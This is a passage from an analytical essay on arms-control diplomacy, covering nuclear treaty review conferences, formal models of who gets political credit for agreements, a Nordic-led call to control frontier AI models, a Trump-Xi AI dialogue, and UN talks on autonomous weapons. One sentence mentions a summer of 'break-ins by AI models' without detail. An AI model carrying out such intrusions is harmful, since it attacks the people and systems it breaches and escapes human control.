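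| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | United States, Britain and Canada | Not yet written |
| 2022 | The nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which Russia had occupied | Russia | Acknowledged in the final draft |
| 2026 | A paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme | Iran, with the United States insisting on the paragraph | Mentioned in the final draft |

The ban treaty did not exist in 2015, and disputes over it did not prevent agreement in either of the later years. In 2022 every country except Russia was ready to accept the final document, according to *10th NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova, 2022). The document acknowledged that the ban treaty had entered into force. Supporters also wanted it to say that the ban treaty and the NPT complement each other, but the nuclear powers would not have accepted that, and no draft included it. Most delegations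 thought the text was weak on disarmament, but the ban treaty's members did not veto it.

The 2026 conference fits the charge of obstruction even less well. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the last draft still referred to the ban treaty, and that the American delegate said his government had been "prepared to join the consensus" on that draft. The United States had called the ban treaty dangerous six years earlier, but was now willing to accept a document that mentioned it.

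The Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to a decision. Elbahtimy (2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*) points out that this spared both governments from having to block it in public.

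The record of conference failures is only weak evidence against the ban treaty. Both conferences held since it was written have failed, compared with four of the nine before 2022. But if each conference had a four-in-nine chance of failing, two in a row would fail about one time in five even if the treaty had no effect.

The ban treaty could still have done harm indirectly, by making its members care less about the older treaty. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the 2026 draft among the Non-Proliferation Treaty's traditional supporters, but he attributes it to what the president had removed from the text, which many delegates blamed on lobbying by the nuclear powers. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers "worked together" to remove commitments to specific steps on their own weapons. Early drafts had mentioned a successor to New START and a promise not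 to use nuclear weapons first, but both were removed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war in Iran and the five powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, puts more weight on the regional dispute and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Both explanations can be true. An agreement on Iran would probably have produced a document in 2026, but one that committed the nuclear powers to very little.

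The ban treaty does not seem to have obstructed direct deals between the nuclear powers either. The United States and Russia extended New START on 3 February 2021, twelve days after the ban took effect. When New START expired five years later, the obstacles to another deal were the ones the governments described in New York that spring, and none of them depended on the ban treaty. Washington wanted talks that included China, China refused because the American arsenal was much larger than its own, and Russia wanted both sides to observe the old limits for another year.

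### The ban treaty's own review conference

The ban treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. Those 26 signatories and 46 observers also attended, bringing the total to almost 150 countries, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. None of the nine countries that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons attended.

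The ban treaty's members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer help. They postponed the trust fund that would have paid for more of this help. They also urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. The older treaty's members could not agree on human control, and the final draft at their May conference had dropped a similar passage. No nuclear power was at the ban treaty's meeting to act on its members' request.

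Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and France had just expanded its compensation law. The timing gives her claim some support, but both countries had faced pressure from veterans and victims for decades, and neither decision affects the size of either country's arsenal.

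Participants said again that the ban treaty complements the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Vietnam's speaker, Viet, had spent May trying to save that older treaty's conference and now called for more countries to join the ban. His workload shows that the two sets of meetings compete for the same diplomats, but also that a government can work hard for both treaties.

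### An experiment with American public opinion

The ban treaty's effect on the nuclear powers depends partly on whether their citizens care about it. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested how easily a government can turn people against the treaty. They used a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans to test the effects of the US government's criticisms of the treaty and of cues about how social groups regarded it.

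Both influences increased opposition to the treaty. The government's own arguments worked best, especially those about security and the treaty's effect on institutions. But the messages barely changed what people thought of nuclear weapons themselves. Most Americans in the study wanted the weapons eliminated eventually, and many apparently still wanted this even as they supported the treaty less.

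Daarstad, Park and Balogh reanalysed the data for the Institute for Replication. They found no coding errors that would undermine the result, and it held when they measured party identity differently. They also found that women's support responded more to criticisms about security, while men's responded more to criticisms about institutions. These differences are less certain than the main finding because they come from splitting a sample of this size into subgroups.

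A government may therefore benefit from claiming that the ban treaty weakens existing institutions, even if evidence from the review conferences doesn't support the claim. It could limit the stigma at home with little downside. But the same results suggest that a president who attacked the treaty would not lose public support for an arms-control agreement with Russia or China, since people still disliked nuclear weapons in general.

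### When a strong treaty blocks a weaker one

Supporters of the strong treaty can block a deal only if they have a veto, and they had one in both cases. The members of the nuclear ban treaty have not used theirs against the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review documents. One reason is that they lost little by accepting a weak document. Its demands on the nuclear powers were weaker than the members wanted, but it gave nobody new permission to keep nuclear weapons. By contrast, the protocol on cluster munitions would have expressly allowed some of what the Convention prohibited.

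Whether blocking such a text protects civilians depends on how much stigma blocking preserves and how many weapons it leaves in use. Suppose that, without the weaker agreement, stigma prevents a share *p* of the use by countries outside the strong treaty. With the agreement, stigma prevents only a smaller share, *q*, because the agreement makes some use respectable. The agreement also removes a share *r* of the weapons that these countries would otherwise use. Blocking leaves 1 − *p* of the use, while accepting leaves (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*), so blocking is better only if *r* is smaller than (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

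Nobody has measured *p* or *q*, but invented values show how much depends on *r*. If stigma prevented 30 per cent of use without the protocol and 20 per cent with it, blocking the protocol would be right only if it removed less than 12.5 per cent of the weapons that mattered. The table applies this test to the different ways of counting the American munitions made before 1980.

| What to count | Share removed by the protocol (%) | Use left if accepted | Use left if blocked |
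|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions in the stockpile | 33 | 53 | 70 |
| Submunitions in the stockpile | 14 | 69 | 70 |
| Munitions the United States still planned to use | 0 | 80 | 70 |

If the Heritage Foundation was right about American plans, the last row best fits the protocol's first years, and the campaigners' decision looks reasonable for those years. The decision looks worse for the period after the twelve-year delay, when the protocol would also have covered newer munitions without safeguards. However, Human Rights Watch expected most of the stock to qualify for an exemption.

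Under the formula, the campaigners' argument fails for a country that stigma does not affect, because *p* and *q* are both zero and any real restriction is better than none. Russia may be such a country. However, a government that indifferent to its reputation might also ignore the protocol, which would make *r* close to zero as well.

A veto in one forum blocks only agreements that the great powers need that forum to make. After 2011, the United States, Russia, China and India could each have scrapped its oldest munitions alone, or they could have signed the same rules among themselves, but they never signed such an agreement. They may have valued the UN's approval more than the restrictions, in which case the world lost less from the 50 countries' objection than the American figures implied.

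The Convention's supporters could have reduced even this drawback by writing a weaker pledge themselves, as the Latin American states did for the nuclear powers in 1967. A protocol that banned the oldest munitions without approving the rest would have met Ireland's condition that the two texts be compatible. The United States might have refused it, since it wanted a treaty that explicitly allowed it to keep its newer weapons. By November 2011, though, the only complete text before the conference was one the Convention's supporters had not designed, and they had less than two weeks to change or reject it.

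## Public launch and who gets the political credit

A coalition that writes a weaker pledge for the great powers still has to get their leaders to sign it, and a leader may refuse otherwise acceptable terms because another government announced them first. Political credit is the approval, status or electoral gain a leader receives for being seen as an agreement's author. Donald Trump can call a rule on testing AI models his achievement if he announces it first, but if he signs it after Finland and Norway have announced it, his opponents can say that he followed two small countries.

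But publicity also helps a coalition. It rewards leaders who join, because their voters see their names on the list. It commits them, since a prime minister who has signed an appeal at the United Nations would find it awkward to oppose that appeal a month later. It also makes refusal more embarrassing. In 1997, for example, a reporter asked Clinton about the countries that shared his position on landmines. A coalition has to judge whether the pressure it gains by going public is worth the credit it takes from the leaders it most needs.

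### A worked example

Suppose a leader signs an agreement if

V + sC − F + P > 0

V is what the policy itself is worth to a leader, C is the total credit available, and s is his share of it. F is what he loses by seeming to follow someone else, and P is the pressure on him to sign. All the numbers here are invented. In this example, the leader mildly dislikes the policy, so V = −1, and C = 4.

If a coalition prepares the text quietly and lets him announce it, he might get three-quarters of the credit (3), lose nothing for following, and face no pressure. His total is −1 + 3 = +2, so he signs. If a rival launches the text in public first, his share might fall to a quarter (1), and he might lose 1 for following. His total is then −1 + 1 − 1 + P, or P − 1, where P is the pressure, so he signs only if P is greater than 1. The table also covers a joint announcement and a second leader who strongly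 dislikes the policy.

| How the text appears | s | F | P | Total if V = −1 | Total if V = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet preparation | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Joint announcement | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Rival's launch, weak pressure | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Rival's launch, strong pressure | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

With these numbers, quiet preparation is worth V + 3 to the leader and a rival's launch is worth V + P. The launch is therefore worth more only if it creates more than 3 points of pressure, regardless of how much he likes the policy. Credit decides the outcome only for a leader who is close to indifferent. A leader who wanted the policy (say V = 2) would sign in every row, and one who strongly disliked it would sign only under heavy pressure.

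The example also suggests why coalitions go public when they perhaps shouldn't. If the great-power leader takes 3 of the 4 points of credit, the leaders who did the work have one point to share. They would get more credit by launching the text themselves, and they would keep some of it even if he never signed.

The formula gives a score of zero to a leader who refuses to sign, but refusal can win credit too, as it did when Jesse Helms praised Clinton for rejecting the landmine treaty. It treats the total credit as fixed, although a leader gets little for signing a text that nobody has heard of. It also treats pressure and credit as independent, but there is some evidence that they are related.

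### What voters reward

*The Power of Compromise* (2020), an article on public opinion and international bargaining, offers the most direct support for the idea that authorship matters. It argues that leaders can reduce or even eliminate the domestic political damage from a compromise by proposing it themselves. This fits the F in the example. But the finding may not fully apply here, because a president who takes up a text written by third countries is in a more complicated position than one who chooses between making an offer and waiting for one.

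Pressure from abroad can make compromise less attractive. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2024) used a survey experiment to study how war, compromise and a foreign government's rhetoric affect approval of an American president. Respondents liked equal divisions of whatever was in dispute, but when the foreign leader spoke aggressively, a president could expect more approval for fighting and less for compromising. The Call for Control is probably too polite to have this effect. The embargo plan that Amadori and his colleagues propose might have it, because the plan would openly threaten the United States.

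A leader's reputation also matters. Mattes and Weeks (2018) ran a survey experiment in April and May 2017 on a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. Some read that he was known as a hawk, who favours confrontation, and others that he was a dove, who favours cooperation. In half the cases he then withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and in the other half he changed nothing.

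The peace gesture reduced support for both types of president, raising disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. Mattes and Weeks then told respondents how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still had less support than if he had done nothing. Respondents trusted a hawk's judgement that peace was in the national interest, and making peace also made him look more moderate. In a series of experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*) likewise found that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation.

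A successful agreement with China could therefore bring real credit to a president with Trump's reputation, and an unsuccessful one would hurt him less politically than it would hurt a dove. The experiment did not vary who had first proposed the policy, so it provides evidence about C but not about s or F. Voters are also more familiar with the idea of withdrawing troops than with testing an AI model.

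### The price of ratification

Voters may not be the audience that matters. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz left them out of their model of arms-control politics in *The Ratification Premium*, partly because voters pay so little attention. A Pew survey in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Far fewer have probably heard of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, so Trump would not have lost much support among ordinary voters by endorsing it. Any damage from seeming to follow rather than lead would have come from Congress, the press and his own pride.

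Their model explains why senators trust a hawk who signs a treaty more than a dove who signs one. Each politician values the resources the country doesn't spend on its military, plus its share of an international prize, which depends on its military effort relative to its rival's. The payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f), where m is the country's effort, f is the rival's, and g measures how hawkish the politician is.

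For example, suppose two countries each spend 30 per cent of their resources on the military and sign a treaty to cut this to 20. If both comply, each keeps half the prize and saves a tenth of its resources, so every politician gains 0.1. If the rival cheats and stays at 30, the complying country's share of the prize falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and its politician's gain is 0.1 − 0.1g. A dove with g below 1 still gains, so a senator can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply. A hawk with g above 1 would lose if the rival cheated, so he would sign only if he expected compliance.

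A dovish president can solve the problem by winning the endorsement of a hawkish senator who knows the subject, usually by spending more on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still some evidence that the treaty is safe, even if everybody knows the president gave something in return, because the senator would demand more for supporting an unsafe treaty.

Kreps and her co-authors checked this against two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon's treaty limiting missile defences passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and he promised little beyond what he already wanted to do. For his own treaty, Jimmy Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, who wanted the defence budget to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and conceded about 4 in December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan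 that month and he withdrew the treaty. George W. Bush's arms treaty of 2002 passed unanimously. New START passed by 71 votes to 26 after Barack Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal.

Two pairs are a small sample, and Carter also happened to be seeking support for a treaty during several crises. But the cases show that credit can cause trouble within a country. In the model, the opposing party gains by denying the president a victory, which affects its votes in the same way as being more hawkish. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, hoped to run for president in 1980. Carter's staff expected him to demand "a huge and well-publicized price" for his support, and he eventually opposed the treaty. A coalition that lets a president take most of the credit may get his signature but give his rivals at home more reason to vote against the agreement.

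### Bargaining in private

Formal theories of secrecy support quiet preparation, with some qualifications. In "Open-Door or Closed-Door?" (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage argued that when the public can watch, negotiators take tougher positions than they believe in to prove their loyalty, which makes talks more likely to break down. Behind closed doors they can compromise more easily, but their voters can't tell whose interests they served.

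Shuhei Kurizaki's "Efficient Secrecy" (2007) showed that private threats can also work in a crisis, because the other side can give way without public humiliation. Scholars had mostly assumed that a threat had to be public to be credible, since a leader who had made it openly would be embarrassed to back down. A quiet proposal to a great power has the same advantage as a private threat, because a president who accepts it does not appear to have yielded to anybody.

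Secrecy can affect who gets credit for an agreement, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 John F. Kennedy privately promised Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, on condition that the Soviet government keep the promise secret. The public saw only the Soviet retreat, which made Kennedy look firm and Khrushchev weak. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, Cuba was among their complaints. The bargain may well have been worth it to Khrushchev, even though the secrecy that protected Kennedy damaged Khrushchev's standing at home.

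Both theories concern a few negotiators who can keep a secret. Twenty governments are less likely to keep one, and even if they did, a secret text would create no stigma. A coalition can prepare quietly or apply public pressure, but it can hardly use one document to do both at once.

### Lloyd Axworthy's surprise

In October 1996 the Canadian government held a three-day conference in Ottawa on antipersonnel mines, and fifty states agreed on a declaration in favour of a ban. None of them had come to start negotiating a treaty. In his closing speech on 5 October, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to return in December 1997 to sign one. He had told the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and the campaign to ban landmines of his plan, but hardly any of the governments in the room.

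The campaigners cheered, but many diplomats were dismayed. Allies including the United States, Britain and France resented not being consulted. Clinton also had some claim to the issue. He had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines at the UN in 1994, and in December 1996 his diplomats sponsored a resolution there urging states to agree on a ban, which passed by 156 votes to none. But in January 1997 his government announced that it would pursue the ban through the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva instead of Canada's process.

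A leader who dislikes following others might well choose Geneva over Ottawa, but there was also a respectable policy reason for the choice. Russia and China belonged to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and were staying away from Ottawa. British and French officials also preferred Geneva at first. They may have been as annoyed as the Americans, or may have thought a treaty without the main producers was a poor one.

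Despite the surprise, the United States joined the Canadian process in August 1997. By then Diana, Princess of Wales, had drawn public attention to landmines by walking through a cleared minefield in Angola. Clinton would probably have stayed out if resentment of Canada had been the main obstacle. He refused to sign a month later over Korea and mixed anti-tank systems, which in the terms of the example means that V was too low. His generals would have raised the same objections to a treaty announced in Washington.

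Britain and France did sign, after voters replaced both governments in May and June 1997. Tony Blair and Lionel Jospin had not chosen the earlier policy, so they could present joining as their own fresh start. Axworthy's method thus worked on two permanent members of the Security Council, but only with the help of two elections. Going public without quiet consultation also helped, because Washington, London and Paris would very likely have asked him to drop the deadline if he had sought their views first.

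### The coalition that waited

The High Ambition Coalition at the Paris climate conference did most of its work in private. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together a small group of ministers in July 2015. They continued to meet and went public on 8 December, four days before the conference adopted the Paris Agreement. By then the group included the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined publicly the next day, and Brazil followed on 11 December.

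The members wanted the agreement to mention a 1.5°C limit on global warming, set a long-term goal, and have governments review their pledges every five years. All three demands appear in the final text in some form. On the last evening, ministers from the group, including the American envoy Todd Stern, walked into the hall together wearing strips of coconut leaf from the Marshall Islands.

The late announcement suited Washington. Because it had not publicly refused anything, it could join without appearing to reverse its position, and it joined early enough to share the credit. India and China accepted the agreement even though they stayed outside the group and had only a few days to feel any pressure.

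De Brum's success is only limited evidence for secrecy, because the United States already wanted a deal. Obama and Xi had announced their countries' emissions targets together in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference. Unlike Axworthy, the coalition also did not need to create a forum, since nearly every government was already negotiating in Paris. Without de Brum's group, governments would probably still have reached an agreement, perhaps with weaker language on 1.5°C.

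The Paris Agreement shows a drawback of letting a president take the credit for an agreement. Obama joined it without a Senate vote, and negotiators changed a "shall" to a "should" on the final day so that he could. Trump could then leave just as easily, and the agreement's association with Obama gave him no reason to stay in it. Kreps and her co-authors expect Democratic presidents in particular to look for ways around ratification as politics becomes more polarised.

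### Three days before the summit

Twenty-two leaders had signed Stubb and Støre's Call by the time it appeared, giving it the advance support that Axworthy's invitation lacked. Like Axworthy, though, the two leaders announced their proposal at the start of a process and without either superpower. There is no public record of whether they had shown the text to Washington or Beijing.

The form of the launch gave Støre and Stubb most of the credit. The Finnish president's list of signatories puts Støre, Stubb and Finland's prime minister first, followed by the others in roughly alphabetical order of country. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes a post by António Guterres welcoming "the leadership of the President of Finland & the Prime Minister of Norway". Leaders of small countries can gain by adding their names to such a list,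 and more than ten signed in the following month. Trump or Xi would have had to endorse a text on their own countries' technology under the names of two Nordic leaders.

The text of the Call contains nothing to embarrass the United States or China. It doesn't mention either country or their talks, and it welcomes other "recently launched initiatives" without naming any, which would have made it easy for either government to praise the Call without joining. Norwegian ministers were also modest about it. When the broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, what a call changes, he partly conceded that it might not change much (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available, because the research frontier belongs to a few companies in a few countries.

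The Call came out on 21 September, three days before Trump met Xi. The timing looks pointed, but the organisers gave other reasons for it. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns expressed by people at AI companies, Anews reported. Finland's president said in a Finnish-language announcement that he would promote the Call during the UN's high-level week, when heads of government gather in New York. The announcement doesn't mention Trump or Xi. Støre and the Finnish president launched the Call at UN headquarters on the day that the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control over AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The week of the General Assembly would have been an obvious time for such an appeal even without a summit in Washington.

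There is no direct evidence that the Call affected the summit. Neither government is known to have credited it, complained about it or changed a text because of it. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles the Call's request for shared reporting of serious incidents, but both followed a summer of break-ins by AI models, which is enough to explain the resemblance. The US-China talks were also already under way when the Call appeared.

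However, the public record might not yet show an effect. A telegram that was private at the time shows that the eight non-aligned states had a small influence on American diplomats in 1962, and a similar message about the Call could exist. For now, anyone who claims that the Call pushed the two leaders together, or that it irritated Trump and weakened the result, is guessing.

### What Trump and Xi wanted credit for

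Both leaders have acted as if they want to be seen as the author of an agreement. Each government used its own name for the AI dialogue after the September summit, and Trump described the Shenzhen guardrails at a press conference before the White House had released any account of the meeting. A press conference serves this purpose better than a joint text because a president can describe the agreement in his own words.

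The announcement came seventeen days after the midterm elections on 3 November, too late to win the president's party any votes, and he can't run for president again. He may have hoped for better approval ratings, a place in history, or simply better news after a defeat. His support for moderate regulation, as long as it did not cost too much, would reassure investors as well as people worried about AI.

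His party's loss of both chambers also made a formal treaty less attractive. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and the Democrats would gain by denying him a victory. They might hesitate to block an AI treaty, though, since many of their voters want AI regulated. An understanding between leaders doesn't need Senate approval, and what he and Xi have announced so far would not require a vote.

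Trump may also have had hawks in his own party to satisfy. Three days before the meeting, his government tightened its controls on chips, which resembles the extra weapons spending that dovish presidents offer to win support for a treaty. Nobody has shown that the controls were meant to satisfy hawks, and the administration had many other reasons to restrict China's access to chips. In 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation as a hawk would help him sell a deal with North Korea, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz disagreed.

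Xi faces no election, so his incentives are different. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that the hawk's advantage depends on having to persuade voters, who know less about foreign affairs than their leader does. An autocrat answers to nobody, or to a small circle of well-informed officials, so a dovish autocrat can pursue cooperation without first proving his toughness. Goldfien's two cases are rapprochements between an elected hawk and an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, and Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat in the 1970s. Trump fits the role of elected hawk fairly well, but Xi is harder to classify as a dove, since his government has spent years building up its forces and pressing its claims in the South China Sea.

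Credit at home is therefore probably less important to Xi than to Trump, but Xi can still gain status abroad, because a regular dialogue on AI presents China as the equal of the United States. Chinese commentators have also claimed that Beijing's partnerships with developing countries led Washington to join the talks, which would mean that China initiated the process.

Trump and Xi can both claim credit without dividing it because they mostly speak to different audiences. Americans hear about guardrails that Trump negotiated, Chinese readers hear about strategic stability, and the two accounts rarely compete. The same is true of smaller states up to a point. Finnish voters can admire Stubb without making Trump any less popular in Ohio, so the example overstates the conflict by assuming a fixed total of credit. Leaders do compete for credit when the world's press covers a single event, such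 as a signing ceremony, and has to decide whose agreement it is.

Trump could host such an event in December, when the Group of 20 meets in Miami. Before then, officials from ten of the countries that launched the Call, or from their partners in the European Union, could quietly give his staff a definition of a serious AI incident. They would have to let him announce it without mentioning where it came from.

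## Autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments are already trying both routes on military AI. From 16 to 20 November 2026, diplomats met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which use sensors and software to select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Geneva conference ended early on the 21st without a mandate for a binding treaty, partly because the United States opposed one.

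### The draft in Geneva

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 members can block a decision. In 2011 smaller states blocked a binding protocol on cluster munitions that the United States wanted. Most smaller states want a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia resist one.

The members decided in 2016 to set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Everyone could accept that wording because an instrument may be a treaty or a list of voluntary principles. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that delegates revised at each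 session. They spent 30 days of formal meetings on it between 2024 and 2026.

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a human sets the target parameters beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the talks, in September 2026, that he read the final definition as depending on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone sent to attack any tank it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon. A missile fired at a particular column of tanks picked out by an officer seems to fall outside the definition, even if the missile selects which tank to hit.

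The December draft prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Armies could not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They could use other systems with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would exercise this control by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also have to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and either be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself.

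The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. The draft contained no such ban, although one of its measures would have restricted the weapons to "military objects". The conditions on lawful weapons could change military practice more, but the draft set no numerical limits. A drone allowed to search five square kilometres for an hour and one allowed to search a thousand square kilometres for a month are both operating within limits.

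### What the great powers removed

Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the draft as a baseline and not to weaken the definition. The group adopted the final text by consensus on 4 September. It keeps the definition but no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes.

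The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours in closed sessions, each side with about ten lawyers. According to Fakti.bg's summary of the report, *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, they deleted a requirement that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. Russia and the United States were on opposing sides over Ukraine, but both had an interest in keeping their lawyers free to interpret the rules. The nuclear powers had cooperated similarly that spring over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

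A week later, the members met to prepare the November conference. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript, shows how far apart the main military powers were:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and thought that autonomous weapons had humanitarian advantages. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that takes.
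- The United States praised the agreed text and said the experts needed more time. It asked for a mandate lasting several years, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law.
- India called the text a balanced foundation but wanted to go on deliberating. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and against a parallel set of rules in another forum.
- China said in a few sentences that it supported the development of rules and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

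China went further on paper in 2022, when it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of any human involvement, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond their makers' expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

Some middle powers are as reluctant as the great powers to accept binding limits. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and its delegate said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Seventeen days later, Türkiye's foreign minister signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The two positions are compatible because the Call does not deal with weapons, so signing it reveals little about a government's willingness to limit its own armed forces. Türkiye is a large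 exporter of military drones and trains no frontier models.

### The Review Conference's decision

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the November conference to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Of these seven countries, only Ireland also helped launch the Call for Control. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

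News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Disputes over procedure also prevented the conference from reviewing how members were applying the convention's existing rules.

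The result is closer to what the United States requested in September than to what the seven countries proposed. It also goes slightly further than Russia wanted. Russia had said that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, but the group now has to produce a text. Smaller states can claim some credit for that. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 76 countries supported negotiations. Seventy of them were full members of the convention, which was a majority of 55 per cent, but the convention does not allow votes.

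### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly votes on resolutions, and its members have supported ones on autonomous weapons four years in a row. In 2023 its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 164 to five to ask the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to three to call for consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

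The United States voted for both of those resolutions but opposed the next one, in 2025, along with Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. In that resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the 156 votes in favour. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC.

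Support has therefore stayed roughly constant while the resolutions have become more demanding. Many governments have evidently moved from wanting to discuss a treaty to wanting to negotiate one. But the United States moved the other way after Trump returned to office, and its vote in Geneva matters more than all of theirs combined.

Campaigners blame the veto that the consensus rule gives every state. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle attributes years of stalemate to states "weaponizing" the rule. The alternatives are a conference that the General Assembly sets up by majority vote, like the one that wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or an independent process like those in Ottawa and Oslo. The General Assembly has enough willing members for a majority. Even if a third of the 163 refused to move the talks out of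 Geneva, the remaining 109 would be more than half of the UN's membership.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is also a precedent for starting in one forum and finishing in another. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, and five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. The great powers had helped to write it, and China, which abstained, joined in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do something similar with the elements of September 2026, which the United States, Russia, China and India have accepted, at least as a non-binding text. The treaty would then lack the provisions that the United States and Russia removed, unless its supporters negotiated to restore them.

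Opponents suspected from the start that the resolutions were a way to move the talks out of Geneva. According to a United Nations record, one delegation told the First Committee in 2023 that the expert group was the "only and best forum" for the subject. Some supporters of a treaty also want to keep the talks there. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September 2026 but cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention, fearing that competing forums would deepen the divisions. Campaigners cannot assume that all 163 countries would follow them to another forum.

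### A treaty among those who do not build the weapons

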